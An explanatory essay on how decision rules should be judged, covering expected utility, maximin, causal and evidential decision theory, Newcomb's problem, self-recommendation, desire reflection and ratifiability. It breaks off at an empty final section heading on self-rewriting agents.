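# Should a decision rule be judged by whether an agent would endorse it on reflection, or by the agent's preferences?

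## Decision rules, preferences and the problem of judging a rule

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options when it cannot be sure which will turn out best. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have proposed many rules for such choices, and two people with the same beliefs, wants and options can choose differently because they follow different rules. This raises the question of how to judge a rule. One proposal is a reflective test, in which the agent uses a rule to choose among decision rules and checks whether it selects that same rule. Another is to judge a rule by how well it serves the agent's preferences.

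### Options, outcomes and what the agent wants

A decision problem consists of a set of options and a list of ways the world might be, which decision theorists call states. Exactly one state is actual, and the agent does not know which. An option together with a state fixes an outcome. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, uses the case of a patient who has one of two illnesses and must pick one of two medicines:

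| | Illness 1 | Illness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Medicine 2 | 0 | 10 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how much the patient values each outcome. His present condition has a utility of 3. He also has credences, numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how confident he is in each state. After talking to the doctor, his credence is 0.4 in Illness 1 and 0.6 in Illness 2.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses holidays to explain the usual method of assigning utilities. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This order doesn't show whether she finds Bangkok almost as good as Cardiff or only just better than Amsterdam. To measure that, we offer her a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as the prizes, and find the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If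 that chance is 3/4, and the scale puts Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. But the method assumes that she values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes, which is already a view about how to choose under uncertainty.

An outcome preference is a ranking of possible outcomes. It differs from a ranking of the available acts, and the two can conflict. Williams (2022), in *Aptness and means-end coherence*, gives the example of a painful massage. The pain is bad in itself and makes his life worse, but he pays for the massage because it improves his posture and health.

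### What a decision rule does

A decision rule is a function that takes a decision problem and the agent's attitudes, such as credences, and returns the options the agent may rationally take. It may return more than one, since options can tie. Pettigrew calls this function a "decision theory", but "decision rule" is clearer, and it leaves "decision theory" free for the wider account that supplies and defends the rule. In the formal paper *Great Expectations. Part II*, a rule returns a complete ranking of the acts, not just a set of permissible ones.

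The best-known rule is to maximise expected utility. An agent following it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an option by their credence in the state that leads to it, adds up the results, and takes an option with the highest total. For the patient, Medicine 1 comes to 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4 and Medicine 2 to 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so by this rule he should take Medicine 2. Another rule, maximin, selects the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome is 3 for Medicine 1 and 0 for Medicine 2, so by maximin he should take Medicine 1, even though his beliefs and wants are the same in both calculations.

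### Causal and evidential decision theory

Which medicine the patient takes has no bearing on which illness he has, but in many decisions the act does bear on the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He overlooks the fact that studying makes passing more likely. To avoid his mistake, a calculation of expected utility has to weight each outcome by the probability of the state *if* the agent does the act, and there are two ways to understand that "if".

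Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as a matter of evidence. It uses the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A), which is the probability of state S and act A together divided by the probability of A. Where u is utility and the sum runs over the states, the value of an act is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S).

In words, EDT ranks acts by how good the agent should expect the world to be, given the news that she does the act.

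Evidence and influence can come apart, however. Somebody tosses a coin of unknown bias and sees heads. That is some evidence that the next toss will also land heads, since the coin may lean that way, but the first toss does nothing to bring about the second. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the expected value of what they would cause, so it leaves out correlations of this kind:

U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A & S).

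Here "A > S" abbreviates "if the agent were to do A, S would obtain". Robert Stalnaker proposed the formula in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published an elaboration of it in 1978. In Lewis's 1981 version, each state, K, is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. The formula becomes Σ P(K) × u(K & A), which no longer uses the probability of a conditional. Under both CDT and EDT, the student should study if passing is worth the effort, because studying is evidence of a pass and also helps to cause one.

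### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the two rules disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would one-box.

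| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that she cares only about the money and that each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. For EDT, taking one box is strong evidence of a full box and taking both is strong evidence of an empty one:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

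V(both boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) arrives at the same two figures. EDT therefore recommends one box, by a wide margin.

For CDT the contents of the opaque box are out of her hands. Let p be her credence that the million is in there. Then

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

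Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is. The predictor's record may well affect p, but p is the same in both lines, so it cancels. The table shows the same result without probabilities, since taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column.

Predictors this good are hard to find, but the rules can disagree without one. With these sums, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) works through concrete set-ups, possible in real life, in which the predictor is far from perfect but accurate enough to make the rules conflict. Some medical cases have the same structure. A condition and a pleasant habit may share a cause, so that the habit is a sign of the condition but does nothing to produce it.

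Most of the literature holds that EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing, but some philosophers disagree. Ellery Eells argued that EDT also recommends two-boxing. On his account, the agent's beliefs and desires cause both her choice and the prediction, so once she knows what they are, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. Critics reply that some agents lack this self-knowledge, and that EDT may then give them the wrong advice. As DiGiovanni recounts in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that even CDT recommends one-boxing, because an agent deliberating in front of the boxes is only finding out what she had already decided.

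The one-boxer and the two-boxer have the same preferences over outcomes. Both rank $1,001,000 first, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing. They disagree about which choice is rational given those preferences.

### Why it is hard to judge a rule

Pettigrew describes decision theory as an account of how to choose means to ends, not of whether the ends are good. A decision rule is itself a means to its user's ends, so it seems natural to judge it by how well it serves them. But, as he points out, judging any means requires an account of which means it is rational to use. Such an account is a decision rule, so we would need to choose a decision rule before we could judge one.

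His example is maximin. Suppose an agent must choose between a utility of 1 for sure and a bet that pays 3 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it does not. Maximin selects the sure thing. Then she must choose between 1 for sure and a bet that pays 0 if it rains and 3 if it does not. Maximin selects the sure thing again, and she ends up with 2. Had she taken both bets, she would have had 3 whether or not it rained. This is a failure by maximin's own standard, since maximin rules out any option that is worse in every state than another available option. But maximin might make up for this failure in other problems, and a bad result in one situation is not usually a reason to abandon a tool. To decide whether the gains outweigh the losses, one has to weigh performance in some situations against performance in others, which is what a decision rule is for.

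Newcomb's problem also shows this circularity. If a thousand one-boxers and a thousand two-boxers face it, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group, the one-boxers leave with $990,000 on average and the two-boxers with $11,000. But once the predictor has filled the boxes, each person would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. Both comparisons are accurate. A defender of EDT will think the first shows which rule performs better, and a defender of CDT will think the second does, so appealing to performance doesn't settle the dispute.

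Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue more generally, in *Winning isn't enough*, that any precise reading of "winning" or "good performance" either counts a very wide range of beliefs and decisions as rational or introduces an objective that needs substantive assumptions to connect it to what the agent ultimately wants. In the discussion beneath the paper, one of them adds that what it means to perform better under uncertainty is "the whole question".

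Philosophers have nonetheless tried several standards. They test a rule against intuitions about cases, and criticize CDT, for instance, for recommending that the agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They also ask how well a rule satisfies the preferences of the agents who use it. Or they apply the rule to the choice between decision rules and check whether it recommends itself.

Philosophers' intuitions about Newcomb's problem conflict. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% favoured taking two boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one. DiGiovanni doubts that agreement would help much, because saying that one should do something only claims that there are decisive reasons to do it, and those reasons have to be found elsewhere. Judging a rule by its results is circular, since some decision rule is needed to weigh the results. Pettigrew therefore turns to self-choice. He argues that letting the rule being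 judged do the weighing avoids begging the question against it.

### What "judging by preferences" can mean

The proposal to go by the agent's preferences sounds simpler than it is, because the phrase covers at least three different activities.

It can mean judging the outcome preferences themselves. Some criticism concerns their coherence. An agent who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C can choose B over A, pay a little to swap B for C, then pay again to swap C for A, which she could have had for free at the start. Other criticism concerns their content, as when somebody wants something cruel or pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of decision theory, like most of the field, sets aside questions about which desires are appropriate. Neither kind of criticism distinguishes the one-boxer from the two-boxer, since both have the same coherent preferences over outcomes.

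Judging a rule by the agent's preferences can also mean judging an act by what the agent now prefers. This is ambiguous, because decision theorists apply the word "preference" to acts as well as to outcomes. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory distinguishes outcomes, which are what the agent cares about, from acts, which are functions that assign an outcome to each state. In Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory, acts are propositions, and the agent ranks them on the same scale as propositions about anything else, such as tomorrow's weather. If an agent prefers, in this wider sense, to take one box in Newcomb's problem, she has already combined her preferences over outcomes with her credences in some way, so her preference cannot independently support that way of combining them. Requiring her preferences to be consistent does not settle how she should combine them either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy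 notes that there are many ways to have consistent preferences, and that perhaps not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's ends.

In the remaining sense, judging a rule means scoring it by what its users obtain. The "why ain'cha rich?" argument against CDT relies on such a score. Anyone who draws one up has to decide which problems to include, how often each comes up, and what to count. Money is a good enough measure in Newcomb's problem, where every user wants the same thing. Where users want different things, the score has to combine how far each user's own outcome preferences were satisfied, and utilities of the kind measured with holiday lotteries can't be added across people without further assumptions. Two people can both put Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, even if one sees Amsterdam as misery and Cardiff as a dream come true, while the other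 sees Amsterdam as bad and Cardiff as slightly less bad.

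## What it means for a decision rule to recommend itself

The reflective test treats the choice of a decision rule as another decision and uses the rule being tested to make it. Whether the rule passes depends on the problems the agent will face and on what she believes and wants when she chooses.

### Choosing a rule as a decision problem

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) quotes a 1982 passage in which the philosopher Brian Skyrms describes how a decision rule can recommend itself. Skyrms observed that choosing a decision rule for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so a sufficiently general rule applies to it. He called the series a "world" and the choice of a rule for it the "world decision problem". A rule may select a conflicting rule in some worlds and itself in others, and Skyrms called it self-recommending in the worlds where it selects itself. Pettigrew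 applies the word to a rule that counts itself among the permissible options, and argues that many alternatives to expected utility theory fail this test. A rule that forbids its own adoption is called self-undermining.

The two bets on tomorrow's weather that made trouble for maximin, each offering 3 or nothing in place of a sure 1, form a small world of this kind. An agent can go through the pair in four ways, with these totals:

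| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Sure thing twice | 2 | 2 |
| Bet on rain, then sure thing | 4 | 1 |
| Sure thing, then bet against rain | 1 | 4 |
| Both bets | 3 | 3 |

Applying maximin to one problem at a time leads her to the first row. Applied to all four rows at once, maximin selects the row with both bets, because its worst total is 3 and no other row guarantees more than 2. In the rule-choice problem for this world, maximin therefore selects a rule other than itself.

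Expected utility maximisation passes here. If her credence in rain is 0.4, the bets are worth 1.2 and 1.8, so she takes both. That row also has the highest expected total, 3 against 2.8, 2.2 and 2. Choosing the best act in each problem gives the best row because the expected total is the sum of the expected values of the two acts, as long as her choice in one problem neither affects the other nor tells her anything about it.

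If choosing a decision rule is itself a decision, then so is choosing the rule for making that choice, and so on. Han-Ti Lin calls this the regress problem of deciding how to decide, and asks what makes it rational to stop at some finite point, as people do in daily life. The self-recommendation test goes up one level and uses the same rule at both levels, without explaining what makes it rational to stop there.

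The self-recommendation test differs from judging rules by how well their users do. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) discusses David Gauthier's 1986 criterion, on which a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect at least as much utility from her choices as she would get with any other disposition. Greene wants to compare decision theories roughly as a pharmaceutical scientist compares drugs, by the effects of using them. Gauthier measures every disposition by expected utility, whatever rule it embodies, whereas the self-recommendation test judges each rule by that rule's own standard. Maximin, for example, is judged only by the worst outcomes it could lead to.

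### Meacham's definition

Skyrms defined self-recommendation relative to a world, whereas Meacham defines it relative to the choosing agent's outlook. For him, a decision problem consists of the agent's current credences and utilities and the acts available to her. A policy, which he calls a "comprehensive strategy", selects one of the available acts in every such problem. A perspective is a pair (c, u) of the agent's credences c and utilities u.

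For a rule X, let Follow(X) be the set of policies that a follower of X might carry out. It can contain several policies, because X may permit more than one act in a problem. Let Best(X, c, u) be the set of policies that X ranks highest by the perspective's credences c and utilities u. Then X is self-recommending from (c, u) when every policy in Follow(X) is also in Best(X, c, u).

The credences in a perspective include beliefs about which decision problems the agent will face. A rule may therefore recommend itself to someone who expects only ordinary bets but not to someone who expects to meet predictors.

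Meacham doesn't require a rule to pass from every perspective. He gives three examples in which EDT fails for reasons that have nothing to do with its merits. In one, the agent knows that a coin has landed heads and that she will have forgotten this by the time she can bet on it. From her present perspective, EDT may rank a policy of always betting on heads above the policies of an EDT follower. By the time of the bet, the follower will have worse credences and might turn down a bet she once knew would win.

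In another example, the agent values only the happiness of sentient beings but expects that one day she will value only money. By her present values, spending her life promoting happiness is better than following EDT, which would soon lead her to collect money at other people's expense. The same exclusion covers people who discount the future hyperbolically, and so switch to a smaller, earlier reward as it comes near.

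The remaining example is an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will give in and drink if she goes. Under EDT, she should stay at home. Yet she should also rank policies of going to the bar and not drinking above policies of staying at home, because she evaluates a policy by how good it would be to adhere to it. The chance of a lapse affects her evaluation only when she considers the act of going out tonight.

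Most sensible rules would fail alongside EDT in these examples, so the examples can't distinguish between those rules. Meacham therefore considers only agents who believe that they will update by conditionalisation, that their utilities will stay the same, and that they have a negligible chance of deviating from the rule. An agent conditionalises on evidence E by setting her new credence in each hypothesis H to her old conditional probability P(H | E). These restrictions make it harder to blame a failure on anything but the rule. Meacham argues that EDT and CDT still fail from some of the remaining perspectives, at least where the agent can't bind herself, that is, irrevocably commit now to a later course of action.

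### The forerunner: immodest methods of forming beliefs

A similar test for belief is older. *Immodest Inductive Methods* (Lewis 1971) considers how a person might choose an inductive method, meaning a systematic way of letting evidence govern degrees of belief. The person wants the most accurate method but can only estimate accuracy, which already requires an inductive method. Lewis compares this to the position of a shopper who finds that *Consumer Reports* and its competitors have all published rankings of consumer magazines. To use a ranking to choose a magazine, the shopper must first decide which magazine's ranking to read.

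On Lewis's definition, method A recommends method B when, by A's own estimates, no rival is more accurate than B. A method that recommends itself is "immodest". Whether a method is immodest depends on which rivals are considered, how accuracy is measured and what the evidence has been so far. Choosing a decision rule involves the same kind of dependence, since a rule can be the best on a short list but not on a longer one.

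Lewis thought that immodesty was necessary for an adequate method but far from sufficient. He borrows the example of a fortune-teller who checks the reliability of crystal-gazing by looking into her crystal ball, where she sees the answer "Yes". Her method is immodest and still deserves no trust. But only an immodest method allows what Lewis calls "stable trust". If a method isn't immodest, some rival is more accurate by the method's own estimates, so somebody who trusts it and wants accuracy should switch to that rival, and then perhaps switch again.

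He applied the requirement to a family of methods due to Rudolf Carnap. Suppose that things come in k kinds, and that a sample of s things contains s₁ of a given kind. Each method in the family sets the credence that the next thing will be of that kind at

(s₁ + λ/k) / (s + λ),

where λ is a number measuring caution. After one red ball, with two possible colours, λ = 2 gives a credence of 2/3 that the next ball is red. With λ = 0 the credence is 1, so a single ball produces certainty. Using a measure of accuracy based on squared errors, Lewis derived that exactly one of these methods is immodest on any given sample, and that it is λ = 0 whenever the sample is empty or uniform.

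He found λ = 0 extremely unreasonable but did not give up immodesty, and instead looked for the fault in his other assumptions, such as the limited class of methods and the measure of accuracy. A critic replied in 1972 that the equations contained a conceptual error, and that once it is corrected, all the admissible methods in the family are immodest. If so, the requirement does not narrow down this family.

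### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

Researchers who study agents that can rewrite their own code or build successors call an agent reflectively consistent if it would approve of keeping its decision rule when able to change it. They call an agent reflectively stable if it would approve only successors that share its rule.

A satisficer has the weaker property without the stronger one. It is content with any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, building another satisficer has an expected utility of 12, and building an expected utility maximiser has an expected utility of 20. Both options meet the threshold, so the satisficer can approve of staying as it is or of becoming a maximiser, which would not accept 12 when 20 was available.

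In the rule-choice problem, a reflectively consistent agent's own rule is one of the permissible options, so the rule is self-recommending in Pettigrew's sense. Reflective stability is stricter and requires the agent's own rule to be the only permissible option. An agent can also be stable in one feature and not others. For example, an agent that wants only paperclips will ordinarily build only successors that want paperclips too, so its goal is stable even if it would replace its method of choosing.

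### Dynamic consistency

A different question is whether an agent will carry out the plans she would choose. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2021) calls a plan rationally choosable if it would be rational to choose in a hypothetical problem whose options are all the possible plans. A plan is rationally implementable if the agent could rationally do what it prescribes at each point. Dynamic consistency requires that a plan be choosable if and only if it is implementable.

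No one would expect this of an agent whose desires change or who updates her beliefs oddly. Schwarz therefore assumes that her basic desires stay fixed, that she updates by conditionalisation, and that she knows this and knows that she will choose rationally at each point. In a follow-up, Schwarz further restricts the question to simple, finite sequences in which the agent learns nothing relevant about the world between choices.

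CDT seems to violate the principle even so, in a case called Newcomb Insurance that Schwarz takes from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if and only if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. Betting that it was accurate wins her $25 or loses her $75. Betting that it was not wins her $75 or loses her $25. The combined payoffs are:

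| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

When she comes to the bet, she is nearly certain that the predictor was right, so she should bet "accurate". But each plan that includes this bet is worse, in both columns, than some other plan. For example, taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate" beats taking one box and betting "accurate" by $50 in each column. If she could choose the whole plan in advance, CDT would rule out every plan that ends with the bet she is going to make.

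The details depend on how CDT handles a choice that undermines itself. On Schwarz's analysis, no pure plan is choosable in the original case, because settling on any of them gives her a reason to prefer another. If she can also toss a coin whose outcome the predictor can't foresee, the plan to toss it and then bet "inaccurate" becomes choosable. On the form of CDT that Schwarz prefers, she will still take one box and bet "accurate".

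Ahmed attacks the usual argument for two-boxing, which says that one should not choose an act if one knows it leaves one worse off than some identifiable alternative. He thinks whatever supports this principle also supports a similar principle for sequences of choices, which CDT violates here. Schwarz replies that an agent controls only her present choice and should treat her later acts like those of another person. Two people who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would be better off if both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone. On this view, an agent should make the most of her situation, which supports the principle for single acts and explains why it can fail for sequences. The violation is then a much weaker objection to CDT. Self-recommendation also requires ranking whole plans, which on this view the agent may be unable to choose.

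### Desire reflection

A rule can also lead an agent into desires that she knows she will later reverse. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. His principle of desire reflection says that the present desirability of X must equal the present expectation of its later desirability:

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X)).

Desire reflection is modeled on a principle for belief from Bas van Fraassen, which uses credences in place of desirabilities. An agent's tastes can change without violating desire reflection, but the agent can't prefer today to have a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning they will prefer an orange for that lunch.

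Someone who violates the principle might pay 10 cents today to change her breakfast order for the day after tomorrow from orange juice to coffee, and another 10 cents tomorrow to change it back. Arntzenius concedes that she could foresee this and refuse the first trade. For his argument he needs only a weaker principle, that violations must not arise merely from conditionalising on evidence. He compares the agent's better-informed later self to a friend who shares her utilities and starting credences but has learned something more. The friend may give advice but not reveal the information, and the agent should surely follow the advice.

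EDT violates the weaker principle in a small version of Newcomb's problem. Mary can take box A alone or boxes A and B. Box B holds $1, and a predictor who is 90% reliable has put $10 in A if he expected her to take A alone. Under EDT, taking A alone is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. Mary types in her choice, and before anyone acts on it she sees what is in the boxes, though by then she is not quite sure what she typed. Whether A is empty or full, taking both is now worth $1 more than taking A alone. So when she types, she prefers A alone while knowing that she will prefer both once she sees the contents.

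CDT values taking both boxes $1 more than taking one, both before and after she looks. Arntzenius proves that CDT satisfies the weaker principle if each hypothesis about the causal situation, together with an act, determines the outcome. If they determine only the chances of the outcomes, the result still holds for information that the agent could get before she acts.

In *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz (2008) doubts that the violation is a fault. In his example, Mary can pay $1 for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, she has a 0.0001 chance of winning without a ticket. She buys one, later forgets whether she did, and then learns whether she has won. If she has won, not having bought a ticket is worth $1,000 to her and having bought one is worth $999. If she has lost, the values are $0 and −$1. In either case, by EDT's measure, she should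 hope that she didn't buy a ticket, and she could foresee this when she rightly bought it.

Schwarz instead proposes a conditional principle: *given* that she will later value X at x, she should value it at x now. This follows from the corresponding principle for belief, and Mary satisfies it. He offers the criticism tentatively. A defender of Arntzenius can reply that the hope comes from EDT's way of measuring value, since by CDT's measure a win is strong evidence that the ticket made the difference, and she has no reason to wish she had gone without it. Still, the lottery shows that an agent can violate desire reflection without making a bad choice.

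### Death in Damascus and ratifiability

Regret can also come from the decision itself, before the agent has learned anything else. Allan Gibbard and William Harper describe a man who must be in either Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow. Weeks ago, Death wrote one of the two cities in an appointment book, based on a highly reliable prediction of where the man would be. The man will die if and only if he is in that city.

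Suppose the prediction is 90% reliable. If he decides on Aleppo, he becomes 90% confident that Death will be there, so under CDT his chance of surviving is 0.1 in Aleppo and 0.9 in Damascus. If he switches to Damascus, the figures swap, so whichever city he settles on, the other looks better.

The missing property is what Richard Jeffrey calls ratifiability. An option is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has decided on it, no alternative has a higher expected utility. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes it as an equilibrium concept for individual choice. Neither city is ratifiable under CDT. Under EDT, as Meacham points out, the problem doesn't arise in this form, because the value of going to Damascus given that he goes to Aleppo is undefined.

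Gibbard and Harper attributed the strangeness to the case rather than to CDT, since any reason the man has to expect to be in one city is a reason to prefer the other. The instability seems harmless there because he still ends up in one of the cities, but it is harder to dismiss in Reed Richter's 1986 version. The man starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall, and will die more unpleasantly if he is still in the desert at night. As he walks towards Aleppo, he grows more confident that Death is there, so he turns round, and the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He wanders for about four hours, thirsty and tired, before he has to head for the nearer city, and he could have predicted this at the start.

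According to *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Harper proposed in 1985 to supplement causal expected utility with ratifiability and with the mixed strategies of game theory, in which a player leaves the choice of an act to chance. Joyce (2009) distinguishes two ways of forbidding foreseeable regret. The strong version prohibits any act the agent knows she will regret. The weak version prohibits such an act only if she has an alternative she would not regret. In Death in Damascus, the strong version prohibits going to either city, which leaves the man no permissible act, while the weak version permits going to either.

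### Which properties imply which

Reflective stability implies reflective consistency for any agent that approves of at least one successor, because that successor must share the agent's rule. The converse is false, and the satisficer is a counterexample.

For a rule to recommend itself, Meacham requires that whatever its followers would do be among the policies it ranks best. Dynamic consistency implies this when the agent knows the sequence of problems in advance and the highest-ranked plans are exactly the choosable ones. For a single sequence, self-recommendation then means that every implementable plan is choosable, which is half of dynamic consistency. It does not require the other half, that every choosable plan is implementable, so a rule can recommend itself even if its followers could not carry out some other equally good plan.

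A longer chain of implications is only a conjecture. It holds that violating desire reflection suffices for violating dynamic consistency, and that violating dynamic consistency suffices for violating reflective consistency. Schwarz's lottery is a counterexample to the first implication as it stands. Mary violates desire reflection, but she has no choices left when her desires shift, so she carries out exactly the plan she would have chosen. The first implication needs at least the further condition that the shift comes before a choice and reverses it, as with the breakfast order. The second implication is plausible where an agent's implementable plan is not choosable and some available rule would lead her to a better one. Where the only failure is that a choosable plan can't be carried out, the definitions don't guarantee that she violates reflective consistency.

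Desire reflection and ratifiability are independent. Arntzenius discusses a case of Andy Egan's in which Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Not pressing it is worth 0 to him. Pressing it is worth 10 if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is. His credence that he is one is 0.01. It would rise to 0.9 if he decided to press and fall to 0 if he decided not to. Under CDT, pressing is now worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. Once he has decided to press, pressing is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89. Once he has decided not to, pressing is worth 10. He will regret either decision, so neither option is ratifiable.

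Yet these numbers satisfy desire reflection exactly. For his credences to be consistent, he must now give himself a 1 in 90 chance of deciding to press, and 1/90 × (−89) + 89/90 × 10 = 8.9. Mary, by contrast, violates desire reflection when she follows EDT and takes box A alone, but her choice can be ratifiable by EDT's measure. Arntzenius notes that an evidential decision theorist will not regret a decision when she makes it, provided that she learns only what she will do and that the values of the options she has ruled out remain defined.

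A decision rule can also recommend itself when no option is ratifiable. In the original Death in Damascus, CDT ranks the two policies equally for a man who starts out thinking each city equally likely to be fatal. Whichever city he goes to, he follows a policy that CDT ranks best, so CDT recommends itself although neither option is ratifiable. CDT does not recommend itself in Richter's version, because from the same starting point it ranks walking straight to either city above four hours in the desert. Ratifiability doesn't guarantee self-recommendation either. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable under CDT, because it comes out $1,000 ahead whatever the agent has decided, but this doesn't settle which rule CDT would select for her before the predictor fills the boxes.

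## The argument that a correct rule must recommend itself

A decision rule that forbids its own adoption seems bad, but showing that it is incorrect takes an argument. Pettigrew gives two. In one, he treats a rule as a tool and asks how anyone could measure its performance. In the other, he derives a contradiction from the assumption that a self-undermining rule is correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the theory of artificial intelligence, reaches a similar conclusion by imagining an agent that can rewrite its own code. All these arguments infer that a rule is incorrect from the claim that it is bad to adopt, and the philosopher Derek Parfit denied that this inference is valid.

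### The argument from performance

Disputes between decision rules often rest on conflicting intuitions. The economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices between gambles that many people find reasonable but that expected utility theory forbids. Critics of the theory rely on those choices, while its defenders rely on the Independence Axiom, a general principle that rules out such choices. Pettigrew points out that even a single person may find both the choices and the axiom appealing and be unable to tell which intuition is stronger. He looks for common ground in the idea that people adopt a decision rule to get as much as they can of what they want.

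His argument has five steps:

1. A decision rule is a means to its user's ends, so we should judge it by how well it serves them.
2. A rule can do badly in some problems and well in others, so we have to weigh its results across the problems its user might face.
3. Weighing results across possible situations is what a decision rule does.
4. To weigh them with a rival rule would beg the question against the rule we are judging.
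5. So we should weigh them with the rule itself, and if it then selects a rival, it has failed by its own standard.

Step 2 is why the weather bets don't refute maximin, even though they leave its user with 2 when she could have had 3 in any weather. There are similar arguments against people whose preferences are circular or will predictably reverse. But each argument concerns one kind of sequence, and the rule may do better in others.

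Suppose, for example, that an agent will face either the weather bets or the choice between the two medicines, and doesn't know which. Her credences are 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in Illness 1. These are the utilities she would get from maximin and from maximising expected utility:

| | Weather bets | Medicines, if Illness 1 | Medicines, if Illness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Expected utility | 3 | 0 | 10 |

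Maximin compares only the worst figure in each row, so it ranks itself above its rival, 2 against 0. Expected utility favors the rival, which brings 3 rather than 2 from the weather bets and an expected 6 rather than 5.4 from the medicines, and so does better however likely each problem is. A critic who averages over the two problems to show that maximin performs worse has therefore already assumed expected utility theory. Whether maximin recommends itself also depends on the rivals considered. A hybrid rule that takes both weather bets but chooses Medicine 1 guarantees at least 3, so maximin ranks the hybrid above itself.

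Pettigrew sees another advantage in his test of self-recommendation. Some philosophers attribute the choices in a sequence to different "timeslices" of a person, and see nothing irrational in timeslices that together lose money. Their view would undermine the argument from the weather bets. It doesn't affect the self-recommendation test in the same way, because some rules fail that test even when the agent expects to face only one further problem.

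Judging a rule by its own standard favours the rule, so passing is little evidence that the rule is correct. A failure is harder for the rule's defenders to dismiss, because they can't object that the critic used a different standard. But the argument treats a rule as a tool, and a person can have good reason to stop using a tool that gives accurate results. For example, someone might throw away an accurate map because the police will arrest anyone who carries one. Pettigrew needs his other argument to show that a self-undermining rule gives false verdicts about which options are rational.

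### The argument from contradiction

The contradiction arises as follows:

1. Suppose that a self-undermining rule R is correct, so that it permits exactly the options that are rationally permissible for the agent.
2. Since R is self-undermining, it forbids its own use.
3. So it is impermissible to use R.
4. But it can't be impermissible to use a rule whose verdicts about permissibility are all correct.
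5. So R is not correct.

The reasoning is valid, and steps 1 and 2 only set out the supposition, so the argument depends on step 4. Pettigrew finds this step obvious, but he considers one objection, that R might be so complicated that the agent could never work out what it permits, and then she might do better with a simpler rule. He replies by stipulating that an agent who uses a rule always ends up with an option that it permits. His conclusion therefore covers only ideal agents, who on his view are always permitted to use whichever rule is correct.

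This deals with complexity, but the phrase "use R" is still ambiguous. It can mean that an agent takes an option R permits each time she has to choose, which is permissible by definition if R is correct. It can also mean that she settles in advance on being someone who will do so. Settling on a rule is a separate act and can have its own effects. The verdict in the rule-choice problem is about settling on R, whereas the correctness of R guarantees only that each later act is permissible. To get a contradiction, Pettigrew has to assume that if each later act is permissible, then so is settling on them in advance.

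The assumption looks harmless in his formal set-up, where the utility of a rule in a given state is the utility of the option it selects there, so adopting a rule has effects only through the agent's choices. But even there, a defender of a self-undermining rule can deny that a series of acts must be rational to choose as a package whenever each act is rational to choose when its time comes. Outside this set-up, other people may respond to how an agent decides, or to what they expect her to decide.

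### An agent that can rewrite itself

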